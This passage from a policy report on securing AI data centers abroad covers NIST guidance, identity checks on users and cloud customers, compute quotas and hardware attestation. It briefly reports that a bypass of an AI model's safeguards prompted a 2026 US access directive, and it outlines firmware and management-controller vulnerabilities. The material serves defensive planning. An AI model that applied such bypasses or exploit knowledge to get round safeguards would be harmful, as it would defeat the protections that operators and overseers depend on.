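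NIST IR 8596, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), organizes AI-related security risks under the headings of the Cybersecurity Framework. It is mainly useful to organizations that adopt AI, such as a bank that sends its customers' data to a model at a foreign site, and less useful to the company building the data center. NIST published it in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, a step before the first full public draft. When NIST wrote its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session that spring, it had received more than 1,400 comments and was still analyzing them. It does not seem to have published a full draft since.

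### The six stages

These documents can be matched to the six stages of a site's life. Two older NIST publications, SP 800-161 on supply chains and SP 800-88 on erasing data from storage media, cover some of what these documents leave out.

| Stage | What can go wrong abroad | What a zero trust rule would demand | Main guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and construction | Workers hide a device, or leave themselves remote access to building controls | Inspect work before crews cover it, and end all construction access at handover | Draft SP 800-82 Revision 4 | Rules for building AI data centers |
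| Purchase and shipping | Someone swaps, alters or diverts a server | Check the goods at each handover, whoever the seller is | SP 800-161 | Reliable records for every part |
| Installation | A server arrives with altered firmware | Isolate it until it proves its identity and software | Draft SP 800-239 | A standard acceptance test |
| Operation | Staff, repairers or customers misuse their access | Check each request, and test each replacement part | SP 800-234 and draft SP 800-239 | Staff vetting, and a rule on who may stop a run |
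| Model deployment | The operator runs an altered or unapproved model | Load only a version that the owner has signed and people have approved | Draft SP 800-239 and the Cyber AI Profile | A rule on who must approve |
| Disposal | Disks leave with data on them, or old chips reach unauthorized buyers | Treat every part as sensitive until there is proof of erasure or destruction | SP 800-88 | Guidance on accelerators, and proof for a distant owner |

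The zero trust rules in the table go beyond what NIST wrote. Rose and colleagues designed zero trust for access to computing resources, and some of it is hard to apply to construction and disposal.

### Construction, power and cooling

Zero trust depends on repeated checks, and walls are hard to check again once they are finished. In the 1980s, American officials discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. American crews eventually had to tear down and rebuild the top floors.

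During construction, inspectors have to check each piece of work before the next step hides it. An inspector independent of the contractor could photograph the cable routes, compare them with the plans and keep the photographs for later repairs. This inspection would be needed whatever the contractor's reputation or nationality. AI705 might eventually supply detailed rules, but the host state would have to admit the inspectors, and someone would have to pay for the delays.

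Certification is likely to be easier to get adopted. Telecompaper's *TIA releases first draft of data centre quality standard* reports that the US Telecommunications Industry Association has drafted DCE 9000, a quality standard for data center operators, suppliers and contractors, and plans to publish the final version in early 2027. A certificate could show that a contractor has good procedures, but it couldn't rule out that its workers hid devices in the walls.

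The controllers that run pumps, chillers, generators and doors are small computers, so operators can check them repeatedly. One danger is that a chiller's installer keeps a remote maintenance connection after the operator takes over. A zero trust rule would close every account from the construction period at handover, keep the building controls on a separate network and give repair companies access for one job at a time.

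An attacker who cannot reach the servers can still benefit from attacking these controls. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate for a new 100-megawatt site, a day without cooling would cost the operator more than $6 million.

Cooling also needs an exception to the usual rule that a system does nothing without permission. A gateway in front of a checkpoint should refuse access if it loses contact with the policy engine. If a chiller shut down in the same situation, a network fault could overheat the hall. The chiller should keep running on its last approved settings and reject new commands until the connection returns. NIST's OT guide accounts for the reliability and safety needs of this kind of equipment, so it is a better starting point than guidance for office computers.

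### Purchase, delivery and installation

Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated, poorly secured and strained by intense demand. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, adds that AI data centers depend on some components made in China. It recommends that governments identify these components and move their production to more trusted countries. A host state on good terms with China may see no reason to pay for that move.

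SP 800-161 and detailed component records can help a buyer learn where a server has been. When the server arrives, the operator still has to decide whether to connect it. A cautious procedure would go as follows:

1. Technicians compare the server's serial numbers and seals with the manufacturer's records.
2. They connect the server to an isolated network, where it cannot reach other machines.
3. They reinstall the firmware from a copy that the manufacturer has signed.
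4. The server produces an attestation through its separate security chip. This step is necessary because a compromised management controller could pretend to accept the new firmware.
5. A long test calculation looks for chips that give wrong results. Guo and Tomlinson report that Google combines hardware screening with software checks and redundancy to deal with silent data corruption.
6. The policy engine admits the server to the cluster if it has passed every test.

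SP 800-239 supports several of these steps, since it explains the dangers of altered firmware and recommends a hardware root of trust. It does not combine the steps into an acceptance test that a buyer could require.

A model owner can check the attestation from another continent, but it has to rely on people at the site to check the seals and serial numbers. It could send its own inspector to examine a random sample of servers. If someone has altered 10 servers in a shipment of 1,000, opening 100 at random gives about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If someone has altered only one, the chance falls to 10 percent. Since one compromised server can corrupt a training run, sampling is a better defense against widespread tampering than against an attacker who alters only a few servers.

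### Operation

More guidance is available once the site is running. SP 800-234 supplies tested controls for supercomputers, and SP 800-239 explains what AI adds to them. The main weakness is staffing. Guo and Tomlinson identify insiders as a critical risk but leave personnel out of their scope, so an operator has to look elsewhere for advice on hiring and vetting staff. Local employment or privacy law may also forbid some of the background checks that an American model owner would expect.

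Repairs deserve as much attention as the original installation. Hardware fails so often that technicians are constantly bringing parts into the building. If those parts skip the acceptance test, an attacker who could not tamper with the first shipment can tamper with a replacement instead.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting the management network in the most protected tier of the site and writing response plans for events such as stolen weights or a tampered checkpoint. At a site with one owner, that owner decides whether to stop a training run during a suspected attack. At a foreign site, the operator may lose income if the run is stopped, while the model owner may lose the model if it isn't. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on who can order a shutdown and who pays for a false alarm.

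### Putting a model into service

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that people approve a model before it goes into service, after confirming that the permissions, the version and the sign-offs are in order. The draft deals mainly with accidents, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

At a foreign site, someone might also deploy the wrong version on purpose. The operator could substitute a cheaper model and keep charging for the original, or the host state could press the operator to run a model with altered answers. Human approval will not prevent either if only the operator's employees give it.

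The draft does not specify who must approve changes. It would be stronger if it required approval from one person at the operator and one at the model owner. The model owner would sign the hash of the approved weights, and the server would load only weights that match it. The host state might reasonably ask for a role too, for instance when the model serves public hospitals. Each additional approver makes an unauthorized change harder but also delays urgent fixes.

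The gateway has to be ready before the first user arrives, because distillation uses ordinary-looking requests. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers to reveal suspicious patterns. Someone in the model owner's organization should know what normal use looks like, since an operator paid by volume has little reason to question a customer who sends millions of requests.

### Wiping and disposal

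SP 800-239 contains no guidance on disposal. SP 800-88 fills part of the gap by defining three levels of erasure. "Clear" protects against simple recovery tools, "purge" protects against laboratory methods, and "destroy" also makes the storage device unusable. If the data on a disk has always been encrypted, the operator can sometimes erase it by destroying every copy of the key.

Disposal starts long before the site closes. A disk that fails in the first week may hold part of a checkpoint, and the usual erase commands may not work on a failed disk. Shredding it on site is safest, but this may conflict with a warranty that requires the faulty part to be returned to the manufacturer.

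Leftover data is less of a concern with accelerators than with disks, because most of an accelerator's working memory loses its contents without power. But a retired chip may still be worth a great deal to a buyer who cannot legally obtain a new one. Guidance on erasing data does not prevent that sale, so the exporting state needs to know what happened to each chip.

A distant owner usually receives a certificate stating that the operator has destroyed the equipment, but the certificate does not prove it. A zero trust rule would require evidence from someone who does not work for the operator, such as an inspector who records each part's serial number before it is shredded. The policy engine should also cancel the device's credentials, so that nobody can reconnect a server that was reported destroyed.

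### How voluntary guidance becomes binding abroad

A license condition can bind a foreign operator to NIST's guidance, but only where the exporter needs a license. Where the rules waive the license requirement, as they do for approved companies in the UAE, the government would have to attach security terms to the waiver.

A model owner can also use contracts to demand the right to inspect the site, require the operator to impose the same duties on its subcontractors, and stop supplying models if the operator refuses. Contracts matter especially for model weights, which no longer have their own US export control category.

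The third route is procurement. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade, and predicts that the final SP 800-239 will influence federal contracts and commercial practice. A host government could also require NIST standards when it buys computing for its own ministries, so the rules would have a local customer's support.

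All three routes need precise wording. A contract clause requiring an operator to "comply with SP 800-239" would be hard to enforce, because the draft mostly describes threats and general measures. For now, a contract would do better to cite individual controls from SP 800-53 or SP 800-234 and add specific tests for the accelerators, the building and the disposal of equipment.

People disagree about how strict these terms should be. RAND, a US research organization, notes that competition between AI companies casts doubt on whether voluntary commitments are enough. It also warns that excessive security requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness. Strict terms abroad could also lead the host state to buy from another country that sets fewer conditions.

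### When the host country's law conflicts

One foreseeable conflict is with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log users' requests, and those logs may contain personal data that the regulation protects. The operator can reduce the conflict by keeping the logs in the host country, limiting who can read them and deleting them after a fixed period. Lawyers can settle most of this before construction begins.

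If a local court orders the operator to hand over a model's weights, a contract that forbids giving outsiders access will rarely excuse the operator from obeying. The model owner may be able to claim compensation afterward, but the copy will still exist.

A technical design can help if it leaves the operator with nothing useful to hand over to a court. The model owner can keep the decryption keys outside the host country and release them only to protected memory that has passed attestation. A court could still order the operator to let officials into the building, and the host state could pass a law requiring companies to keep the keys inside the country. The two governments could agree in advance to rule out such demands, although a later government might abandon the agreement.

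As a last resort, the model owner can revoke the keys and shut the model down. A shutdown would protect the weights only if no one had already copied them, and it would cut off every hospital and ministry that relied on the service. A host state may therefore insist on advance notice, which would also give an uncooperative operator more time to copy the weights.

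## Verifying people and organizations

A policy engine can apply its rules only to somebody it recognizes. "Identity verification" is the usual name for this step, but the phrase covers four separate questions:

1. Is this the person named on the account?
2. Whom do they work for?
3. What may they do?
4. On whose behalf are they acting?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Suppose a materials scientist from Milan logs in to a data center in the Gulf. Her passport is genuine, her university employs her, and the site has approved her project. She could still be running the calculation for a friend at a company that US law bars from using the chips. Software can check her name fairly well. To check her employer and permissions, it relies on records that somebody has to keep up to date, and there may be no record of the friend.

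### Proving who someone is

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) deal with verifying people's identities. They cover employees, contractors and private individuals who use US government systems over a network, so a foreign data center has to follow them only if a contract, license or local law requires it.

*NIST SP 800-63A-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues) describes identity proofing, in which a person applying for an account gives evidence of who they are to a credential service provider, the organization that issues the credentials. *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the requirements for authentication, which happens whenever the person logs in. Each process has three levels.

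| Level | Identity proofing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider checks basic details against evidence such as an official document | One factor, such as a password, is enough |
| 2 | The provider needs stronger evidence and a more careful match between the evidence and the applicant | The person needs two different factors, and the service must offer an option that resists phishing |
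| 3 | A trained agent deals directly with the applicant at a controlled site and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint | The person needs a phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its hardware |

An organization chooses the two levels separately. A data center might accept level 2 for a customer who rents a few chips and require level 3 for anyone who can copy a model's weights.

The 2025 revision also adds controls against forged media, such as deepfakes, and injection attacks, in which someone feeds false video straight into the checking software instead of holding a picture up to a camera (NIST, 2025). A model owner that checks a foreign operator's staff by video call needs these controls more than an employer that meets its staff in person.

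Even the highest levels establish only who the person is. According to a US government guide, *Mapping of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 Identification and Authentication Controls*, proofing shows that the applicant is a specific physical person. Authentication then gives confidence that whoever is logging in controls the right credentials and is the same person as last time. Granting access is a separate decision, which NIST's glossary describes as usually an automated evaluation of the person's attributes. Someone else has to supply attributes such as the person's employer, job or citizenship.

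Federation, which the guidelines also cover, can help verify the scientist's employer. She logs in through her university, which sends the data center a signed statement about her. The statement can include her position, and it is reliable as long as the university updates its records when she leaves. It does not show whom she is helping at a given time. The subject in NIST's *Digital Identity Model* is always a person, so an AI agent working for her would need different credentials.

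### An outside researcher at KAUST

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, runs supercomputers that are subject to US export controls. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage*, issued on October 24, 2024, explains how people get access to the CPU partition of the Shaheen III supercomputer and to Ibex, a cluster that includes some GPUs. The procedures do not cover Shaheen III's later GPU partition, which is closer to an AI data center and has third-party oversight.

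Suppose a climate scientist at a Portuguese university wants to run a simulation on the CPU partition.

1. **Organizational application.** Someone with authority at her university prints, signs, scans and emails a form. KAUST will not consider her account or her project before it has this form. The university decides who may sign, and it has to tell KAUST if that person changes.
2. **Individual application.** She applies online, as does everyone else on the project.
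3. **Screening.** KAUST checks her and her university against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties. A match normally means refusal. If the only match is to the Unverified List, which names parties whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm, KAUST's computing committee can still approve access after consulting the university's lawyers.
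4. **Project approval.** The project's leader submits a detailed proposal, which needs the committee's endorsement and the approval of the vice president for research. The work has to fall within listed fields, such as climate, desalination or materials science. Military, intelligence and weapons work is forbidden.
5. **Progress reports.** At least every three months, the project's leader describes everything the project has done on the machine, compares progress with the plan and gives an expected completion date.
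6. **Lapse.** If she does not use her account for more than 60 days, KAUST disables it, and she has to ask the administrators to turn it back on.

Most of this happens once.

| Step | What it helps establish | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational application | Her employer | Once, with updates if the signatory changes |
| Individual application | Her name | Once |
| Screening | Whether a US list names her or her employer | Before access, with no set date for a repeat |
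| Project approval | What she may do | Once for each project |
| Progress reports | What the project has done | At least every three months |
| Lapse | Whether anyone still uses the account | Continuously |

The only continuous check in the procedures measures whether an account is being used, not who is using it, so a thief could keep a stolen account open by using it every day. The progress reports are periodic and depend on the honesty of the people who write them.

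If the US government added a user's university to the screening list a week after KAUST checked it, the procedures would not require KAUST to check again, though it may well do so in practice. A zero trust rule could easily close this gap by having software compare every active account with the list each time the list changes.

KAUST users may not let anyone else use their IDs, but they could run a colleague's program themselves. KAUST can deny access to anyone it finds supporting military or intelligence work, but it has to detect that work first. It could compare each user's activity with the project it approved. Simulations of missile airflow, for example, would be out of place in a climate project, but KAUST would have to check usage to notice them.

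Ibex accounts, by contrast, stay open as long as the person has an active account in the university's directory. In the terms that KAUST (2024) issued in March, the 60-day lapse had applied to all the laboratory's systems, including Ibex. The October version therefore dropped an automatic check on the cluster that has GPUs, although it also states that outsiders need both screening and the committee's approval to use the GPUs. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* adds a review of each request to buy such chips but does not govern who uses them afterward.

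### The directive of June 12, 2026

KAUST has weeks to examine an applicant, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to sort all the users of two AI models at once and could not.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

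The government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order applied even though the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

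The information an AI company normally holds would not have been enough to identify foreign nationals. A network address suggests where someone is, but a French citizen can be in Boston. A payment card shows which bank issued it. Even a passport would not have settled every case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of a foreign national excludes lawful US residents, so the company would also have needed some users' immigration records. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, so the AI company may see only the employer's account.

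Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so it could ask some users for a government ID. In *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, Gizmodo judged that this was unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. Checking some users in certain circumstances does not sort hundreds of millions of users. The Council on Foreign Relations thought such a distinction would be nearly impossible to enforce quickly for widely distributed software.

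The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether letting a foreigner use a model remotely counts as releasing technology to them, and so as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change. Anthropic had fixed the safeguard by training a new filter that, it says, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Its announcement describes no new way to check nationality, so a second order of the same kind could have had the same result.

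A perfect nationality check would have helped American users in June, but it would do little for a data center abroad, where most staff and customers are foreign nationals. An order like this one would close the service to almost everyone there, however well the operator had verified them. An operator abroad needs to know in advance which foreigners it may serve and on what conditions.

Those conditions are still unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing new AI models, so it is uncertain which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner had already argued, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the June order made a nominally voluntary program compulsory in practice.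 Also in June, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Verifying a few known organizations is far easier than verifying the general public, but someone has to decide which organizations to include.

### Checks on cloud customers

Companies that rent out computing have a similar problem, with fewer and larger customers. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that they check customers somewhat as banks do. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), nicknamed after the banking phrase "know your customer", would apply to infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent processors and storage and run their own software on them.

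Before opening an account for a foreign customer, an American provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and a telephone number
- the network addresses it uses to log in, with dates and times
- for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it

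The provider would then verify the customer with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would need procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not reach that belief. It would also recheck the information from time to time, certify its program to the department every year, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

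The proposal covers services that American companies own, including those hosted abroad, so an American company's data center in Malaysia would have to comply. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips outright and sells computing under its own name would not have to, unless it resells an American provider's service.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have finalized the proposal, so it currently imposes no duties. Congress has considered a different approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that these controls have traditionally not applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not seem to have done so by early December. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not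 pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

In the meantime, the November 2026 rule on rented chips partly serves this purpose, but it depends on what the exporter knows about a data center's customers. US export regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by refusing to ask about those customers. Still, the rule does not give exporters a checklist like the one the 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers.

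### Hidden owners and hidden customers

A company can pass a check on its own name while someone else controls it. The 2024 proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. If five partners each hold 20 percent, none reaches the ownership threshold. A partner who gives the orders could still qualify through substantial control, but share registers will not show who that is. A company that belongs to a foreign government may have no individual owner.

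A new company is also hard to screen because it will not be on any list and has no suspicious history to find. The provider can ask where its money came from, why it needs so many chips and who its directors worked for last year. But honest start-ups have short histories too, so the answers more often give grounds for suspicion than proof. The provider could give a new customer limited capacity at first and more as it builds up a record, which would reduce the loss from a wrong decision.

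Checking ownership does not help when an authorized customer passes its access to somebody else, most simply by reselling it. Under the proposal, an American provider would have to make sure its foreign resellers run the same kind of identity checks. If it knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A customer can also use its access to do work for someone else. Suppose an approved company in Singapore trains a model to a client's specification and sends the client the finished weights. The client never logs in or appears in the data center's records, and because it doesn't need to rent a processor, identity checks on resellers' customers may miss it. A consultancy that runs simulations for other firms does much the same thing, usually for ordinary reasons.

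Login checks can't detect a customer that is secretly working for someone else, because the person logging in is the authorized customer. The operator may have reason for suspicion if a third party pays the bills, the company uses far more computing than its business seems to need, or large files go to an unfamiliar address soon after a training run. The contract can require the customer to declare whom it is working for and let the operator audit the answer. The customer can lie, but a false declaration gives the operator clear grounds to cut off access.

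### Limiting the amount of computing

Because purpose and clients are hard to verify, some governments may prefer to limit what any customer can do. In the Korea Economic Institute paper on access and computing, ChangHee Kim proposes a "compute quota", which caps the total AI computing one actor may use over time. An export license could then state how much computing an actor may use, for what purpose and over what period.

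Kim compares an organization that trains a model on 100 GPUs for six months with one that uses the same GPUs for two days of testing. A rule that counts chips treats them alike, but the first uses about 437,000 GPU-hours, roughly 91 times the second's 4,800. A data center's job scheduler already has to track which job is using which chips, so the policy engine could stop a job that reaches its GPU-hour limit.

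Setting the limit is harder. GPU-hours are a poor unit because chips differ in speed, so a quota should probably count operations. If each GPU in Kim's example sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the six-month run would total about 6 × 10²³ operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes its duties on high-performance systems starting at 10²⁶ operations, around 160 times more. A quota at that level would miss the run in Kim's example, while one low enough to catch it would also catch a good deal of ordinary university research.

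Kim acknowledges that a model's capability also depends on its design, its data and its engineers' skill, and so proposes quotas where heavy computing is closely tied to advanced training or high-risk uses. Allied public research institutions would have different ceilings from companies and state-affiliated bodies. Kim suggests testing the quotas in a few areas, such as military-relevant training, before any wider use.

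A quota limits the harm an undetected client can do, because the client can't use more computing than the authorized customer is allowed. But the quota depends on the identity checks it is meant to support. One owner with five shell companies would get five quotas, and a customer with accounts at three data centers could use a full quota at each. To prevent this, operators would have to share ownership records and usage totals across companies and borders, and they may be reluctant to show competitors how much their customers buy.

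### Nationality, discrimination and privacy

Nationality is a poor proxy for loyalty, since citizens can sell secrets and many foreigners have spent years protecting them. The June directive showed the drawback of screening by nationality, because some of the people who built the barred models were foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone could lock out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

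One argument for nationality rules is that even a loyal person's home government may have legal power over them or threaten their family there. This risk is real, and it supports giving nationality more weight for the most sensitive systems. But it varies greatly between countries and people, so it does not justify treating a Canadian and a North Korean alike, as the June order did.

KAUST's procedures are more selective. KAUST admits organizations and nationals from two groups of countries, subject to screening and the terms of the export license. One group includes China and Russia, and neither includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. These seemingly permissive procedures apply to a CPU partition and a mixed cluster, where the stakes are lower than at a large AI site.

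Screening can also discriminate by accident. Suppose a data center screens 10,000 applicants, five of whom are on a list, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 100 innocent people along with the five. Those 100 are likely to have names that are common in the listed countries or have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If staff reject every match, they will mostly be rejecting people for their names.

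The usual remedy is to have a person compare other details, such as a date of birth, before refusing anyone. Applicants should also be able to learn why they were refused and challenge the decision. KAUST's committee can make exceptions for parties on the Unverified List, but the procedures describe no appeal for outsiders the university turns away. An appeals process would cost little compared with the supercomputer and would help the operator correct its records.

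Identity checks create a privacy risk because they produce records of passports, employers and login times that a thief or a government may want. At a foreign site, the host state may be able to demand these records. A journalist who uses an AI model there may fear the local police more than hackers. In its March 2024 terms, KAUST told users to expect no privacy on its systems and warned that it could give evidence of possible crimes to the authorities without notice.

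The 2024 cloud proposal would limit this risk by requiring providers to restrict who can read the records and to protect them, for example with encryption. Providers would also have to keep the records for years, since investigators may need them long after a customer has gone. Collecting less data would be safer. The 2025 revision of NIST's guidelines adds digital wallets that the user controls. A trusted body could check someone's passport and employer once, then put a signed statement in the wallet that they meet a particular license condition. The data center would see that statement instead of the passport.

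This moves the sensitive file to whoever issues the statement, so the choice of issuer matters. A host government would be convenient for local users, but the exporting state may not trust it and dissidents won't. The statement should also expire quickly because people change jobs, and a year-old statement would have the same weakness as a screening that nobody repeats.

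## Identifying machines, software and AI agents

A data center can verify every engineer's identity and still have the wrong machine in a rack or the wrong program running on it. The main defense is attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of its own hardware and software.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. RFC 9334 defines three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier examines the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. The document doesn't specify message formats, so two products can both follow it and still be incompatible.

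### Releasing a model to a server abroad

Suppose an American company wants to run its model on a rented server in Brazil with eight NVIDIA GPUs. The company has already sent the encrypted weights there and kept the decryption key. The server is the attester, and the company is the relying party because it has to decide whether to release the key. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a manufacturer wants to stop its customers from copying a machine learning model.

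1. **A key fixed in hardware.** The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key at the factory, along with a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who copied the secret keys at the factory could forge evidence later.
2. **Measured boot.** As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next, and a security chip typically combines the hashes into a running value *v*. For each new hash *m*, it replaces *v* with the hash of *v* and *m* together. A malicious program that loads later cannot undo this calculation to remove its own entry. Measured boot only keeps a record, whereas secure boot refuses to load software that lacks an approved signature.
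3. **A fresh challenge.** The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. **The signed report.** The server signs its measurements together with that number.
5. **Comparison with reference values.** The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It then compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
6. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the company's key broker, the program that holds the decryption key, sends it to the server. In the system that *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes, only the protected memory that passed the check can decrypt the key.

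If the operator has changed the boot software, the measurements will not match the verifier's reference values and the weights will stay encrypted. An honest operator can fail the same check by installing a firmware update before the verifier has the new values. The two companies should agree on how to schedule updates, or routine maintenance could take the service down.

The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. A server that started in March and signs a report in June may be reporting what it loaded in March. If an attacker broke into the running program in May, the boot measurements would not show it. The company could require a restart every few weeks, which would limit how long some intrusions last but cause brief interruptions.

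### Processors and accelerators

A server's main processor and its GPUs need separate checks. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory is encrypted with keys that the operator's software never holds. Most of the model's computation runs on the GPUs, outside that memory. Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment, because it depends on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data sent to it.

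*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how NVIDIA's H100 GPU identifies itself. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs the attestation report. Different firmware should therefore produce a different signing key.

The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU's driver supplies some of them, including the root. Since an attacker may control the driver, the verifier replaces that root with its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, and if any differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails verification.

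If the processor and the GPU produce separate reports, an operator could pair its own processor's report with one from somebody else's GPU. The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* prevents this by placing the GPU's report inside the processor's, so that one signature covers both. This works as long as the processor's signing key stays secret.

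NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt data moving between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The model's weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that encrypting them there would slow every memory access too much, so the GPU instead controls which programs can read them. The memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues expect that trying to probe it would probably destroy the hardware.

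### Who runs the verifier and publishes the reference values

In the Brazilian example, several companies share the work.

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server, with its processor and eight GPUs |
| Issuer of the chips' certificates | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPUs |
| Publisher of reference values | The chipmakers for their firmware and drivers, the model owner for its own software |
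| Verifier | A chipmaker's online service, or one that the model owner runs |
| Relying party | The model owner, through its key broker |

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an online service that checks GPU reports and another that publishes the reference values. Intel's service can check the processor and pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA. It accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so checking a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take at least 1,250 requests.

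A model owner can run its own verifier, but Intel notes that its local option still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. An operator that ran the verifier could approve its own altered server, so NVIDIA tells customers to set up the verifier and key broker in a trusted environment. For the American company, that probably means its own premises or a cloud provider it already relies on.

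The dependence on NVIDIA could worry Brazil. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's combined check returns only an error. A hospital system that had to restart during the outage might be unable to get its decryption key. A US order forbidding NVIDIA to serve Brazil could have the same effect for much longer.

RFC 9334 describes two arrangements, the second of which would reduce the problem. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to the verifier. In the "passport model", the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties, so it could still use a recent result during an outage. A result that stays valid for a week would keep the hospital running through most outages, but an intrusion could go undetected for up to a week.

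During these checks, NVIDIA's reference-value service also collects network addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs. An exporting state might find those records useful for locating chips, but the operator may not want a foreign supplier to keep them.

The model owner needs a list of the particular chips it has approved, because a machine can pass the checks without being allowed to have the model. A smuggled H100, for example, is still a genuine H100 and can pass NVIDIA's checks. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a business that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

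### Firmware below the operating system

Most security software runs inside the operating system, so it cannot easily check the boot firmware, which runs first, or the baseboard management controller, which runs separately. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that the controller works even when the server is off. Guo and Tomlinson write that the controller can also change boot settings, so an attacker who controls it may be able to plant malicious boot firmware. A customer who rents a whole physical server may have a similar opportunity.

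One flaw in these controllers, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. It affects MegaRAC, controller software made by AMI. The Stack reports that a remote attacker could use the flaw to create an administrator account without a password, and lists Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the affected server makers.

The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. In June, CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added it to a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing doesn't include the number of servers affected.

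Older flaws also remain open. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (July 2026) reported that researchers had found more than 36,000 vulnerable controllers connected directly to the internet. A well-run AI data center would keep its controllers on a private network, but that would not stop an insider or an attacker who had already reached the management zone. NVIDIA researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centers and built nine working exploits.

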